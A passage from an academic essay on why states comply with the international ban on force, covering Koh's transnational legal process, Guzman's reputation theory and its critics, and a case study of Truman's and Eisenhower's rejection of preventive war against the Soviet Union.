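Koh's theory allows part of the process to take place before a crisis. If earlier disputes have left rules and habits in the government, those can operate even when outsiders know nothing. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration announced that it would apply certain protections for prisoners in wars between states "out of a sense of legal obligation". The protections come from a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has never ratified. The administration was not ready to say outright that they were already binding custom, but Koh (2018), in *International Law vs. Donald Trump*, argues that the commitment has since changed from policy into law.

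Other commitments are less binding. In 2013 Obama issued detailed guidance on when the United States could kill terrorism suspects away from active battlefields. The law professor Laura Dickinson, whom Koh quotes, notes that such policies can be "sticky" but usually do not bind later administrations as legal findings do. The first Trump administration replaced the guidance in 2017. Drawing on Dickinson's example, Martin also worries in *The Assumptions of Koh's Transnational Legal Process as Counter-Strategy* that a policy can look like an internalized legal rule, or take the place of one, while leaving the legal question unanswered.

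Congress also requires the president, under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end their use after 60 days unless it approves. *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* quotes President Trump's report on the June 2025 strikes, which called them "necessary and proportionate" and "consistent with international law". The paper considers his arguments weak. Still, an administration with little respect for international institutions thought it should claim to have followed international law. But that claim, like other public justifications, is not evidence that anyone reconsidered the strikes.

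The 60-day limit has been easier to avoid. In 2011 Koh defended the Obama administration's view that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and so was not subject to the limit. *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* contrasts this with a rare success for Congress in 1983. After US Marines came under fire in Lebanon, Congress passed a law declaring that the 60-day period had begun, but the law also let the mission continue for another eighteen months.

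These rules also have a different purpose from Article 2(4). They determine who in Washington may order a war. Congress can approve a war that international law forbids, as it did with Iraq in 2002. The rules support the ban on force only indirectly, by causing delay and making a president explain the plan to people who might object. Rules about prisoners and targets reach military staff more directly, but they apply after a government has decided to fight.

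### Interests and bad interpretations

A sceptic can argue that internalization reflects states' existing interests and does not change them. On this view, governments write into their own law the rules they already find useful, and habit is a vague explanation for why they would keep the others. One test is whether a government still follows a rule after it becomes inconvenient. The United States kept to the ABM Treaty in 1985 but decided to leave it in 2001, although even then it followed the treaty's own withdrawal procedure.

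Koh, like Howse and Teitel, would resist choosing between law and interest. He also argues that law, policy and politics are too intertwined in government to be realistically separated. That is probably a fair description of how officials work, but it makes his theory hard to test, because any mixture of pressures that ends in compliance can count as transnational legal process.

The process can also spread a looser rule. Koh has argued that humanitarian intervention without Security Council approval is not always illegal, and has urged government lawyers to agree on narrow conditions for it. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objected. If Koh's view prevailed, interaction and interpretation would have worked as the theory describes, and governments would have internalized another exception to the ban on force. Martin accepts the theory only if the interpretation falls within a reasonable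 range, a requirement Koh endorses. That requirement has to come from outside the theory, because the three stages work equally well for a bad interpretation.

American practice suggests that the danger is real. Koh writes in his 2025 essay that generations of executive-branch lawyers, mostly in good faith, wrote opinions that together gave the president extraordinary powers. Each new opinion could rely on the last. The State Department's 2026 statement on Iran similarly built on an earlier speech.

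### One-party states

Most of Koh's agents need freedom to act. Gerard Smith could criticise his own government in public, and Nunn could read its secret files and cut its budget. Nobody in China has that combination of powers. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and an activist who campaigned against a military plan would risk prison.

Koh thought that states other than liberal democracies could also internalize international law. In 1997 he criticised theories that treat a state's political character as fixed, arguing that dealings with other countries can help to change it. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found some support for this in the Soviet Union, where scientists who met Western colleagues at conferences brought back ideas about arms control. He noted that the centralised government gave outsiders few ways to influence it, but could adopt their ideas quickly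 once they had persuaded the leader. The Soviet admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar fits this pattern, since it came after Gorbachev had changed the country's policy from the top.

Rules that depend on one leader may disappear with that leader, and foreigners have trouble seeing how committed the leader is to them. *Trump 2.0* (Mohanty and Ranjan, 2026) observes that China and India have mostly operated within the existing legal order, "or at least present themselves as" doing so. In a democracy, hearings and lawsuits help outsiders tell whether a government is following the law or only appearing to. A government that cannot tell whether a rule binds its rival may be less willing to let its own lawyers restrain it.

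### Undoing an internalized rule

During the first Trump administration, Koh treated American politics as a test of his theory. In his 2018 account, Trump's opponents used an "outside strategy" of lawsuits and an "inside strategy" of resistance by officials who kept to established rules. Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but was following the treaty's slow withdrawal procedure. Koh called the general result "resigning without leaving", because the United States stayed in most institutions but did less in them. He compared the resistance to Muhammad Ali's "rope-a-dope", in which Ali leaned on the ropes while his opponent tired himself out with punches.

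Koh was also taking part in the contest he described. Murphy (2018), in *Trump vs. International Law*, notes that Koh's book explains why Trump's initiatives had stalled and sets out a "counterstrategy of resistance". In response to similar comments, Koh said that his theory had always included a duty to influence the process. Goldsmith (2019), in *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and International Law*, concluded that Koh had overstated how far the process checked Trump, and a reviewer in Opinio Juris' *Trump vs. International Law* (2018) compared the strategy to bringing rope-a-dope to a gunfight.

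Later events supported the doubters. Koh's leading example of successful litigation was the challenge to Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, but the Supreme Court upheld a version of the ban. The United States did leave the Paris agreement in 2020. Koh's successes came mostly from areas such as immigration and climate, where opponents had time and could go to court. Neither strategy prevented Trump from having the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed in Iraq in January 2020, an act that Koh considers illegal.

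In *National Security Resilience and Reform*, shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025, Koh still expected that the rule of law "bends more easily than it breaks" and predicted friction from courts, states, allies and the civil service. By the autumn he was much gloomier. Trump had dismissed seventeen inspectors general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who advise commanders on whether orders are lawful. He had also ordered the executive branch to treat only his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling. Lower courts blocked early initiatives in more than a hundred rulings, but no court stopped the attacks on Venezuela or Iran.

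An inside strategy depends on officials within the government. Mohanty and Ranjan accept Koh's view that officials limited the damage in Trump's first term, but argue that he is overcoming their resistance in his second. They warn that his changes could also become entrenched and outlast him, because habits that once made officials slow to abandon a rule could then make them slow to restore it.

Legal justification has become less regular. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's memorandum on the Venezuela raid dealt only with American law and expressly left international law aside. Verfassungsblog's *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code* argues that this reluctance to give legal reasons is a more radical break than offering poor ones, as earlier administrations did. But the government gave legal reasons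 again three months later, in the State Department's long defence of the Iran war.

Koh believes that the drift of power to the president can still be reversed. He also argues that the old system relied on an assumption made by lawyers who wrote generous opinions on presidential power, that any president would be restrained by a sense of public duty or shame. A president can discard that restraint at once and replace a legal adviser within a day, but statutes are harder to remove. A 2023 statute forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of Congress. Congress has never passed a comparable law requiring the president to obey Article 2(4).

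## Reputation, retaliation and reciprocity as costs of breaking the law

Koh's theory depends on people inside a country who can object to a breach, and a president can dismiss some of them. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, explains compliance by what foreign governments, which are harder for a president to remove, might do to a state that breaks the law. He set out the theory in "A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law" (2002) and expanded it in *How International Law Works* (2008).

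Guzman assumes that states are rational, pursue only their own interests and attach no value to obeying the law for its own sake. He therefore leaves out the sense of obligation that the Chayeses, Franck and Koh all describe in some form. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) defends this choice by arguing that no other coherent model yields predictions about how states will behave.

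### Three costs of a breach

A state with a reputation for keeping its promises can get more in return for new ones, because other states believe it. If it breaks a rule, they trust it less and offer it worse terms in later agreements, or refuse to make them. Guzman compares reputation to collateral that a state puts up whenever it makes a commitment.

Retaliation is a punishment, such as trade sanctions, by which the injured party also does some harm to itself. A state loses reciprocity when the other side stops keeping its half of the bargain. If one party to an arms treaty builds more missiles than the treaty allows, the other will probably do the same.

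In simplified form, a state breaks a rule when

G > R + T + L

G is what the state gains by breaking the rule instead of complying. R, T and L are the costs it expects in reputation, retaliation and lost reciprocity. Each cost is discounted for delay and for the chance that it never arises.

Guzman relies most on reputation. Sanctions hurt the state that imposes them, so when a breach harms many states, each would rather let another state impose them. They can all think less of the offender, however, without hurting themselves.

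Some of the consequences that deter states from attacking have little to do with law. Guzman mentions a border that states respect because crossing it would probably start a war. The victim of an invasion would fight back even if there were no UN Charter, so a state that holds back only for fear of this is complying with the ban on force without being restrained by it. The law itself deters an attack through the consequences it adds, such as sanctions from countries that would otherwise have stayed out of the quarrel.

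### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a state that breaks the rule suffers only a loss of reputation, which reduces the cooperation it receives by 2 units a year, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.95, next year's loss is worth 1.9 today, the following year's about 1.8, and so on. If the losses never end, they add up to 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38, so the state would not break the rule for a gain of 10.

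Now suppose the state expects the present international order to matter for only two more years, perhaps because it foresees a great war or a rival's decisive weapon. The loss shrinks to 2 × (0.95 + 0.9025), or about 3.7, which is less than the same gain of 10. The state is as patient as before, but it has fewer years in which to lose anything. With these figures, a gain of 10 becomes worth taking once the horizon falls to five years.

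Secrecy also reduces the expected loss. If there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will trace the breach, the expected loss falls from 38 to 19. That still exceeds a gain of 10, so a state with a long horizon would be deterred unless the chance fell below about 26 per cent.

A breach damages a state's reputation only if it gives other governments new information. Suppose they do not know whether a state is patient and stands to lose 38 units by breaking a rule, or impatient and stands to lose 3.7. If breaking the rule would gain it 2 units, it will comply in either case, and they learn nothing. This is why, in Guzman's example, Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. They also learn nothing if the gain is 50, because the state would break the rule in either case. If the gain is 10, only a patient state would comply, so other governments can tell from the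 state's choice which type it is.

### When survival is at stake

Guzman conceded in a 2002 article that the laws of war, territorial limits and arms agreements "are unlikely to be affected by international law", because the stakes are too high for a modest loss of reputation to count. Four years later he still thought that other considerations outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade. Blandford (2011) quotes the 2002 passage in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* to dispute it.

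If other governments believe that any state in the same danger would have attacked, they learn nothing new about the attacker, so there is no damage to its reputation for the gains from attacking to outweigh.

However, other governments have to know how great the danger was, and Guzman's simple model assumes that they do. With preventive force they seldom know, because the danger is a forecast and the evidence for it is mostly secret. A state that attacks out of real fear may look like one that attacks for advantage. A frightened government therefore has a reason to publish its intelligence, but an opportunist has a reason to exaggerate, so other governments have grounds to distrust what either publishes.

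### Goldsmith and Posner's scepticism

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner begin with much the same assumptions as Guzman and arrive at a bleaker conclusion. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005) they argue that customary law has no influence of its own on what states do, and they doubt that treaties can solve problems that need many countries to cooperate. They accept that states care about their reputations, and use this to help explain agreements between two countries. In larger groups they expect reputation to do much less. Guzman sets out their reasons:

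- A state can have a good name in one field and a bad one in another.
- Some treaties are obsolete, so breaking them need not harm anyone's reputation.
- States want other reputations too, and these may conflict with a reputation for obeying the law.
- Compliance varies from treaty to treaty, which is hard to explain if reputation is what produces it.

Guzman answers that these are reasons to expect reputation to matter more in some cases than in others. Nobody expects states to comply with an obsolete treaty, so others learn nothing from a breach. Reputation is also only one of many influences on compliance, and because the others vary from treaty to treaty, compliance should vary too. He says reputation works at the margin, where it can tip a close decision.

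The argument that the costs of breaking the law can tip a close decision is a good answer to anyone who thinks international law never matters, but it gives law only a small part in decisions about war, which may not be close. Thompson (2012) observes in *Coercive Enforcement of International Law* that sceptics have pressed their case hardest on the use of force, and that even Henkin, who believed in a "culture of compliance", gave retaliation and sanctions a crucial role.

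### Separate reputations

Goldsmith and Posner took their first argument from the political scientist George Downs, the critic of the managerial model, and the mathematician Michael Jones. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) imagine that you hire a teenager to build a website and then discover that he doesn't know how. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and find somebody else to look after your house while you are away. If he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he is bad at programming, and you still let him look after the house.

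Downs and Jones think that after a state breaks an agreement, other governments become warier only of its agreements that are open to the same sort of pressure and that it values no more highly than the one it broke. A recession might drive a country to raise tariffs without making it any more likely to break an arms treaty. Downs and Jones report that examples of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in every other are "virtually nonexistent" in the literature.

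States do sometimes punish a breach in one field by withholding something in another. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. Downs and Jones see this as coercion that had little to do with China's reputation. The United States chose a field in which exclusion would hurt China, whereas a government that no longer trusted China would have cut back cooperation wherever Chinese cheating could do it the most harm.

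The United States refused to conclude new nuclear arms agreements while the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood. The refusal can be seen both as a reputational cost, because Soviet cheating on a new treaty would have been dangerous, and as coercion, because Gorbachev badly wanted a treaty. Either kind of cost can deter a breach, but coercion lasts only as long as a state is willing to keep applying it.

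If Downs and Jones are right, an attack damages a state's reputation less than it would if the state had a single worldwide reputation. A country that bombs a reactor because it fears for its survival gives its fishing partners no reason to think it will cheat on quotas. Past good conduct is also a poor guide to how a state will act when the stakes are high. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player can build a reputation while little is at stake and exploit it when the prize is large. A great power could keep hundreds of minor treaties for decades without revealing what it would do if a rival seemed about to overtake it for good.

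Guzman replies that separate reputations make the law stronger in some fields. If a country's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each breach of trade rules damages that reputation more, and a country that wants more trade agreements has a strong reason to comply. By the same reasoning, a country that doesn't expect to want more security agreements has little reason to protect its reputation in security.

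In his 2008 book Guzman also argued that a state's reputations in different areas of law overlap, so a breach in one area damages its reputation in others, most of all in closely related ones. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, doubts even this. If a Green party wins an election, its government may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules and comply with environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Such a breach would reflect a change of policy and would not be evidence of contempt for law in general.

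### Whose future is it?

Brewster's main objection is that Guzman treats the state as one very long-lived person. A bad reputation will harm the state for decades, but the government that decides whether to break the law may be out of office in two years. If that government does not care about its successors, it will count the loss in the worked example as 3.7, even though the country will eventually lose 38.

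A government's concern for reputation also changes while it is in office. Brewster suggests that an American president may care more about the country's reputation abroad in the first year than in a re-election year. Parties outlast their leaders, but they also have to win elections. A secure dictator might look decades ahead, while one facing an uprising may think only about surviving it.

Other governments may blame the leader rather than the country. Brewster discusses how the Bush administration's treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay damaged America's reputation. If foreigners blamed that administration, its successor could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitutional system that gives presidents great discretion in wartime, the damage could last until the system changed. Brewster points out that a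 reputation based on the constitutional system would have less influence on the president, who can do little to improve or worsen it.

Blandford, writing in 2011, replies that the decision-makers in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had stayed essentially the same for a long time. He adds that outsiders find another country's politics hard to read, so they may not trust a new government to be different. This is a fair reason to think reputations survive some elections, but it does not show that leaders take the later costs into account.

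Leaders have less to lose from breaking the law when their tenure is short or the international order is short-lived, but the two problems call for different remedies. A law that made it harder for a president to act alone might protect the country's long-term interest from a leader about to leave office. It would have less effect if legislators also believed that any losses would stop mattering after two years.

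### A reputation for resolve

A state may also want a reputation for resolve, so that others expect it to carry out its threats even when doing so harms it. Goldsmith and Posner point out that a state that wants to coerce others may cultivate a reputation that conflicts with one for obeying the law.

Suppose a president has warned that the country will never let a rival build a certain weapon. The rival starts building it, and the president's lawyers advise that a strike would be illegal. Allies may welcome restraint, but the rival may conclude that the country's warnings are bluffs. If holding back would reduce its credibility by 30 units, the gain from striking rises from 10 to 40, more than the full reputational loss of 38 in the worked example.

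Guzman is right that a state's reputation for obeying the law is still a reason against the strike. But a leader who worries a lot about reputation may then be more willing to attack than one who does not.

The president helped create this conflict. Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as attacks, and a government that had threatened only what the law allows would not have to choose between showing resolve and showing reliability. A promise to defend an ally against invasion is lawful, and keeping it shows both. Publicly threatening to attack a rival over weapons it might acquire is riskier, because the government's credibility then depends on an act that most lawyers consider illegal.

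A government may also break the law to be what Brewster calls a "good global citizen", for example by using force without Security Council authorisation to stop a genocide.

### What other governments conclude from a breach

The theory works only if other governments notice breaches and change their expectations. Guzman admitted in 2006 that scholars' understanding of reputation was "primitive". *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a later review article in *World Politics*, describes progress towards a consensus that reputation matters, and towards knowing when observers are most likely to judge a state by its past. Much of this work concerns resolve, however, and a rival's past may show that its threats are serious without showing whether it will obey the law.

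*In the Court of World Opinion* (Appel 2012) provides more direct evidence. It compiles data on which states had a legal right to use force in international crises between 1946 and 2005. The data include crises in which nobody used force, so they avoid the main weakness of Muharemović's study, which looked only at apparent breaches.

Appel found that leaders were less likely to escalate to large-scale force when the law prohibited it than when they had a right to use it. International organisations were also more likely to support the side with the legal right. He thinks these findings are connected because a state that expects outside support can more credibly threaten to fight back, which discourages the other side from attacking.

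A rival explanation is that states usually acquire a right of self-defence because somebody has attacked them, and a state under attack tends to fight whatever the law permits. Appel used statistical controls and matching, and checked whether the law merely coincided with leaders' interests. His results held up, but such methods can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure.

His finding about international organisations is also not quite evidence of reputation, because they were reacting to the current crisis rather than predicting how a state would behave in the next one. It is still useful to a government planning an attack, since a lack of support during the war may matter more than a lack of trust afterwards.

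Governments can influence how people react to a breach. *Strategies of Contestation* reports a survey experiment on alleged violations of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Governments could reduce the backlash by how they responded to an accusation, although their supporters' views on foreign policy limited which responses they could use. Foreign ministries may react differently from voters because they have their own lawyers and intelligence. But allied governments answer to voters too, and may find it easier to help an offender whose excuse those voters accept.

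Even with good data, scholars could use reputation to explain any decision. If a state complies, they can say that the cost to its reputation was high, and if it does not, that the cost was too low. Brewster (2009) complains in *Unpacking the State's Reputation* that reputation has become an "error term" that makes such theories "invariably correct". To avoid this, scholars need to assess the cost before looking at the decision. They could use cabinet minutes in which a minister predicts that an ally will close its bases, as long as they also looked for cases in which ministers made the same prediction and the state attacked anyway.

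### What allies can withhold

Exclusion from future treaties, the penalty Guzman stresses, is a poor punishment in arms control because the state that cheated may be the one the others most need in the treaty. Brewster makes this point about climate agreements and extends it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A state at war also depends on favours that others can refuse without leaving any treaty. Blandford calls these informal cooperation and gives examples including troops, bases, permission to fly over a country's territory, votes at the UN and voluntary economic measures. Intelligence from allies is another example. Sanctions against a rival work much better if other large economies join in, but they may be reluctant to help a government that has just broken the law.

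These costs can arrive immediately, in which case a short time horizon does not reduce them. Suppose an ally refuses to let the attacker use its bases, which costs the attacker 7 units today. For the state that looks only two years ahead, the total cost rises from 3.7 to 10.7, more than the 10 it would gain by attacking.

The two American-led wars against Iraq, which Appel uses as case studies, suggest that such costs are real. In 1991 the Security Council had authorised force, and allies covered most of what the United States spent. In 2003 the Council had not authorised force, the United States paid for most of the war itself, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. But the wars also differed in other ways. Iraq had conquered Kuwait in 1990 and had done nothing comparable in 2003, and Turkish politicians were also worried about public opinion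 and the Kurds.

The refusal did not prevent the invasion of 2003, and the limits that Spain and Britain placed on military cooperation did not prevent the attack on Iran in 2026. Allies have the most influence over a state that cannot fight without them. They also have to know about the plan in time to object, so they have little influence over a cyberattack or an act of sabotage that doesn't require foreign airfields.

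### Looking dangerous

Blandford argues that Guzman underestimates how much states lose by breaking security rules because he considers only whether others will trust the offender's promises. Other states may also start to fear the offender and respond by forming alliances against it, building up their own forces or refusing it help. For a government worried about its safety, this is far worse than a bad deal in the next treaty.

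Any large attack frightens people, but Blandford claims that illegality adds to the fear because it draws attention to the attack and suggests that the attacker will not respect limits it once accepted. He also claims that illegality makes a joint response easier. He borrows the game theory idea of a "focal point", which helps people coordinate because each expects the others to notice it. Two friends who lose each other in a city, for example, might both go to the main railway station. A border or a treaty limit can work in the same way for governments deciding when to act together.

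Blandford finds this pattern at the start of the Cold War, when Soviet breaches of wartime agreements helped cement an alliance system that favoured the United States. He also considers Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. He concludes that the democracies should have organised a common defence around breaches of the rules, whereas people often cite Munich as a reason to attack early.

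A later example is Finland and Sweden, which stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War but joined after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasion would have alarmed both countries even if no law had prohibited it, so their decision does not show how much the law mattered. The invasion's illegality may have made membership easier to argue for at home and in NATO's capitals, but that is hard to establish.

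Goldsmith and Posner could reply that weaker states sometimes side with a dangerous power instead of opposing it. Blandford answers that states have historically opposed such powers more often. Which one a government does probably depends on whether it thinks it could be the next target. Canada and Australia supported the American attack on Iran in 2026 and had little reason to fear one themselves.

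Blandford accepts that a breach works as a warning only while people believe the rule separates dangerous states from the rest. By the 1930s many people thought the Treaty of Versailles was obsolete, so German violations of it were a poor guide to how dangerous Germany was, and other governments found it harder to agree on a response. Breaches of Article 2(4) could lose their value as a warning in the same way if powerful states keep attacking others under weak legal excuses and their allies say little.

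Where the warning of a hostile alliance still works, it can influence even a leader who thinks only about survival, because such an alliance threatens survival. It has the least effect on a leader who expects the attack to leave their own country too strong for any alliance to challenge.

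## Why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, 1945–1954

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and came to see it as a danger to every free country. The Soviet veto in the Security Council left them no lawful way to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme. Some American officers, officials and politicians wanted to attack anyway, while there was time. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower refused, and their governments' secret papers record some of the reasons.

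### A monopoly with few bombs

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, made an early case for force in a memorandum of January 1946. He wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. His wording suggests that he did not expect his government to do this.

It also lacked the means. In *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) give these figures for the two stockpiles, the Soviet ones being estimates:

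| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

In May 1949 a committee under Hubert Harmon, an Air Force general, estimated that bombing seventy Soviet cities under the current war plan would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industrial capacity if every bomb reached its target. The committee did not think this alone would make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The plan was for a general war, but a strike on a few Soviet reactors could easily have started one.

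American leaders also thought they had more time. In mid-1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949. The United States therefore lost the chance to attack a Soviet Union without atomic weapons before anyone in Washington knew that the chance was ending.

### Worst cases after the Soviet test

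Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September 1949. In response, Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission to consider a hydrogen bomb, as he recalled that November in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). The government could answer the Soviet bomb by building a more powerful one, and soon chose to.

Some airmen wanted to strike first. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), they reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the side that attacked first would have a great advantage, and it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. In one general's words, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." This logic applies most directly to an imminent attack, but anyone who expects war eventually can use it to argue for starting one now.

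Fear of the growing Soviet stockpile made the argument more urgent. On 29 April 1950 General George Kenney wrote to Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, that an official estimate of Soviet bombs was much too low. Kenney (1950) thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 300 by mid-1952. He admitted that the true number could be much lower, but wrote that the United States had to plan for the highest number possible. He reminded Vandenberg that Americans had underestimated Japan before the Second World War.

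Kenney's figure was about six times the later estimate for 1952. He also thought the Soviet Union might be running two more reactors than he had counted. Poor intelligence made the danger look greater, but it also made a successful strike less likely, because nobody could be sure of hitting every important site.

### NSC 68 on starting a war

In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze completed *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy for the National Security Council. It warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a devastating surprise atomic attack. The review compared carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength, and recommended the build-up.

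Nitze's group took the case for war seriously. Some advocates of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was only waiting for a convenient time to use all-out force. The State Department made a similar claim about Iran in 2026, when it described the US attack as part of a continuing war. Others argued that free countries could mobilise properly only in wartime, which the group called "a powerful argument in the light of history".

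The group objected on military grounds that the attack probably would not win the war. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but the Kremlin would still have the forces to dominate most or all of Eurasia. In the long struggle that followed, Western Europe would lose its free institutions and much of its ability to recover.

Nitze's group also objected on moral grounds. It wrote that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that the shock of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It expected many people, especially in Western Europe, to doubt that the war was just or that the United States had tried hard enough for a peaceful settlement. It would then be difficult to build a decent international order, even after a victory.

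Nitze's group concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless it was clearly a response to "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered". Most lawyers draw a similar line between pre-emptive and preventive force, but the group cited no law in reaching its conclusion. In the same chapter, it mentioned the UN Charter only when discussing negotiations, for example when it recommended that any terms offered to the Soviet Union be consistent with the Charter.

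The moral objection is partly a prediction about how other people would react, so it does not prove that the officials thought a surprise attack was wrong. They may have included war and isolation as options partly to make an expensive build-up look moderate. Still, they were writing in secret and already had a strong military objection, so they would have had little reason to add a moral one if they thought their readers would find it silly.

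### "Aggressors for peace"

Four months later, on 25 August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for preventive war in a speech at the naval shipyard in Boston. The Korean War had begun two months earlier. Time reported an audience of 100,000 and said that Matthews, a lawyer with little naval experience, had spoken out deliberately.

Pace quotes the speech in *What Are We Waiting For*. Matthews wanted the United States to declare itself willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He accepted that democracies did not usually seek harmony through violence, but he justified an exception by citing the American Revolution. He called its patriots "aggressors for freedom" because they had started a war in a holy cause, and said Americans could now become "aggressors for peace".

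The State Department promptly disowned the speech. Within days the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, over an even blunter statement. Time's *Background For War* (1950) quotes him as saying that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". His next command was a wing in Wichita Falls, Texas, that trained aircraft mechanics.

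Matthews was treated more leniently. According to Time's *The Administration Off to Ireland*, his speech had angered Truman, but he remained Navy Secretary until the next year, when Truman nominated him as ambassador to Ireland, a job he had long wanted.

Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast from the White House on 1 September 1950, calling it "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (text at the Truman Library). The government had practical reasons to repudiate Matthews and Anderson. Their statements could alarm allies or persuade Soviet leaders to strike first, and Anderson had in effect publicly offered to start a war. But the reason Truman gave was the sort of country the United States was, and Nitze's group had given a similar reason in secret.

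Truman did mention the Charter in the broadcast. The first of his eight statements of American aims was that the United States had pledged to seek peace through the UN and would keep its word. His rejection of preventive war came seventh, and he did not connect it to the pledge, though he could easily have said that such a war would break it.

The Charter may have influenced Truman indirectly. He presented the war in Korea, which 53 of the UN's 59 members supported, as a fight for the rule of law. An unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union would have discredited that claim and probably lost him much of that support. Officials who wanted to keep the coalition therefore had a reason not to attack that depended partly on the Charter, even if nobody described it in legal terms.

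American opinion was less united against preventive war than Nitze's group assumed. Pace finds that many Americans supported such a war in 1950 and 1951, because they thought atomic bombs were certain to win it and did not know how few the country had. A man in New York sent Matthews a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For". Letters to Matthews are a poor sample of public opinion because he had just proposed a war, but they show that the president could not rely on every voter to find the idea repugnant.

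### Eisenhower in private and in public

The strongest evidence that a president considered preventive war is a private memorandum Eisenhower sent to John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. Eisenhower wrote that deterrence would require the United States to be constantly ready to do the enemy more harm than it suffered. He feared that if the country had to maintain that position indefinitely, the cost would lead to war or some kind of dictatorship at home. In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment.

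Eisenhower was describing where an endless arms race could lead, not proposing an attack. But he treated preventive war as something a responsible leader might have to consider, and he gave the moral argument that leaders must protect the next generation. That belief can conflict with the belief that democracies do not start wars.

Eisenhower sounded very different at *The President's News Conference* of 11 August 1954. Asked about growing calls for preventive war, he said it was "an impossibility today". It would leave cities in ruins, thousands of people dead and mangled, and transport and sanitation destroyed. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said, and he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

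Later a reporter asked Eisenhower whether his objections were only military. He said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", against the idea, but that it was too unthinkable to make them worth discussing. He did not mention law specifically, though he may have included it in "everything else".

The change from 1953 is not necessarily a contradiction, since a president might consider a terrible possibility in private and reject it in public to reassure people. He might also have become more certain about rejecting it over the year, as thermonuclear weapons increased the likely destruction. Records of his advisers' discussions in December 1954 suggest that rejection had by then become settled policy inside the government as well.

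### The rejection becomes policy

On 13 December 1954 the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) circulated NSC 5440, a draft of US basic security policy. The planners expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike "a crippling blow" at the United States within about five years. They thought only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power, and wrote that starting such action was unacceptable to the United States and its main allies. Paragraph 35 said that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war or ...".

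The State Department proposed adding more reasons, again none of them legal. Provocative acts might lose the government the support at home that it would need if it later had to fight. Soviet leaders might also decide to start a war themselves if they thought the United States was bent on one.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the draft too cautious. Around this time they warned, in a paper that the State Department has published, that if existing trends continued, the country might within relatively few years be unable to afford a military force that could defend it. Such a forecast can make preventive war seem prudent.

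When the Council discussed the draft on 21 December, Dulles began by saying that "of course we have ruled out preventive war", according to the record of the National Security Council (1954). He also opposed a milder proposal to use American atomic superiority to break up the Soviet bloc, because it would probably cause a general war and certainly divide the allies. Even if it worked, the Soviet Union would still have its bombs. George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, said preventive war was "obviously out".

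Eisenhower still raised the idea of preventive war as a warning. When Humphrey suggested giving up most of South Asia, the president replied that this would make preventive war necessary, since losing India would lead to the loss of the Middle East. He seems to have been trying to win an argument about India, but the remark shows that the idea had not disappeared from his thinking.

The Council adopted an amended policy on 5 January 1955, and Eisenhower approved it two days later. A later National Security Council report still called preventive war unacceptable, against China as well as the Soviet Union. By then officials no longer had to reopen the question every time the Soviet arsenal grew, because they could point to a rule in their own planning documents. This is much what Koh would expect of an internalized norm, although this norm had not come from international law.

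### A rule about surprise attack

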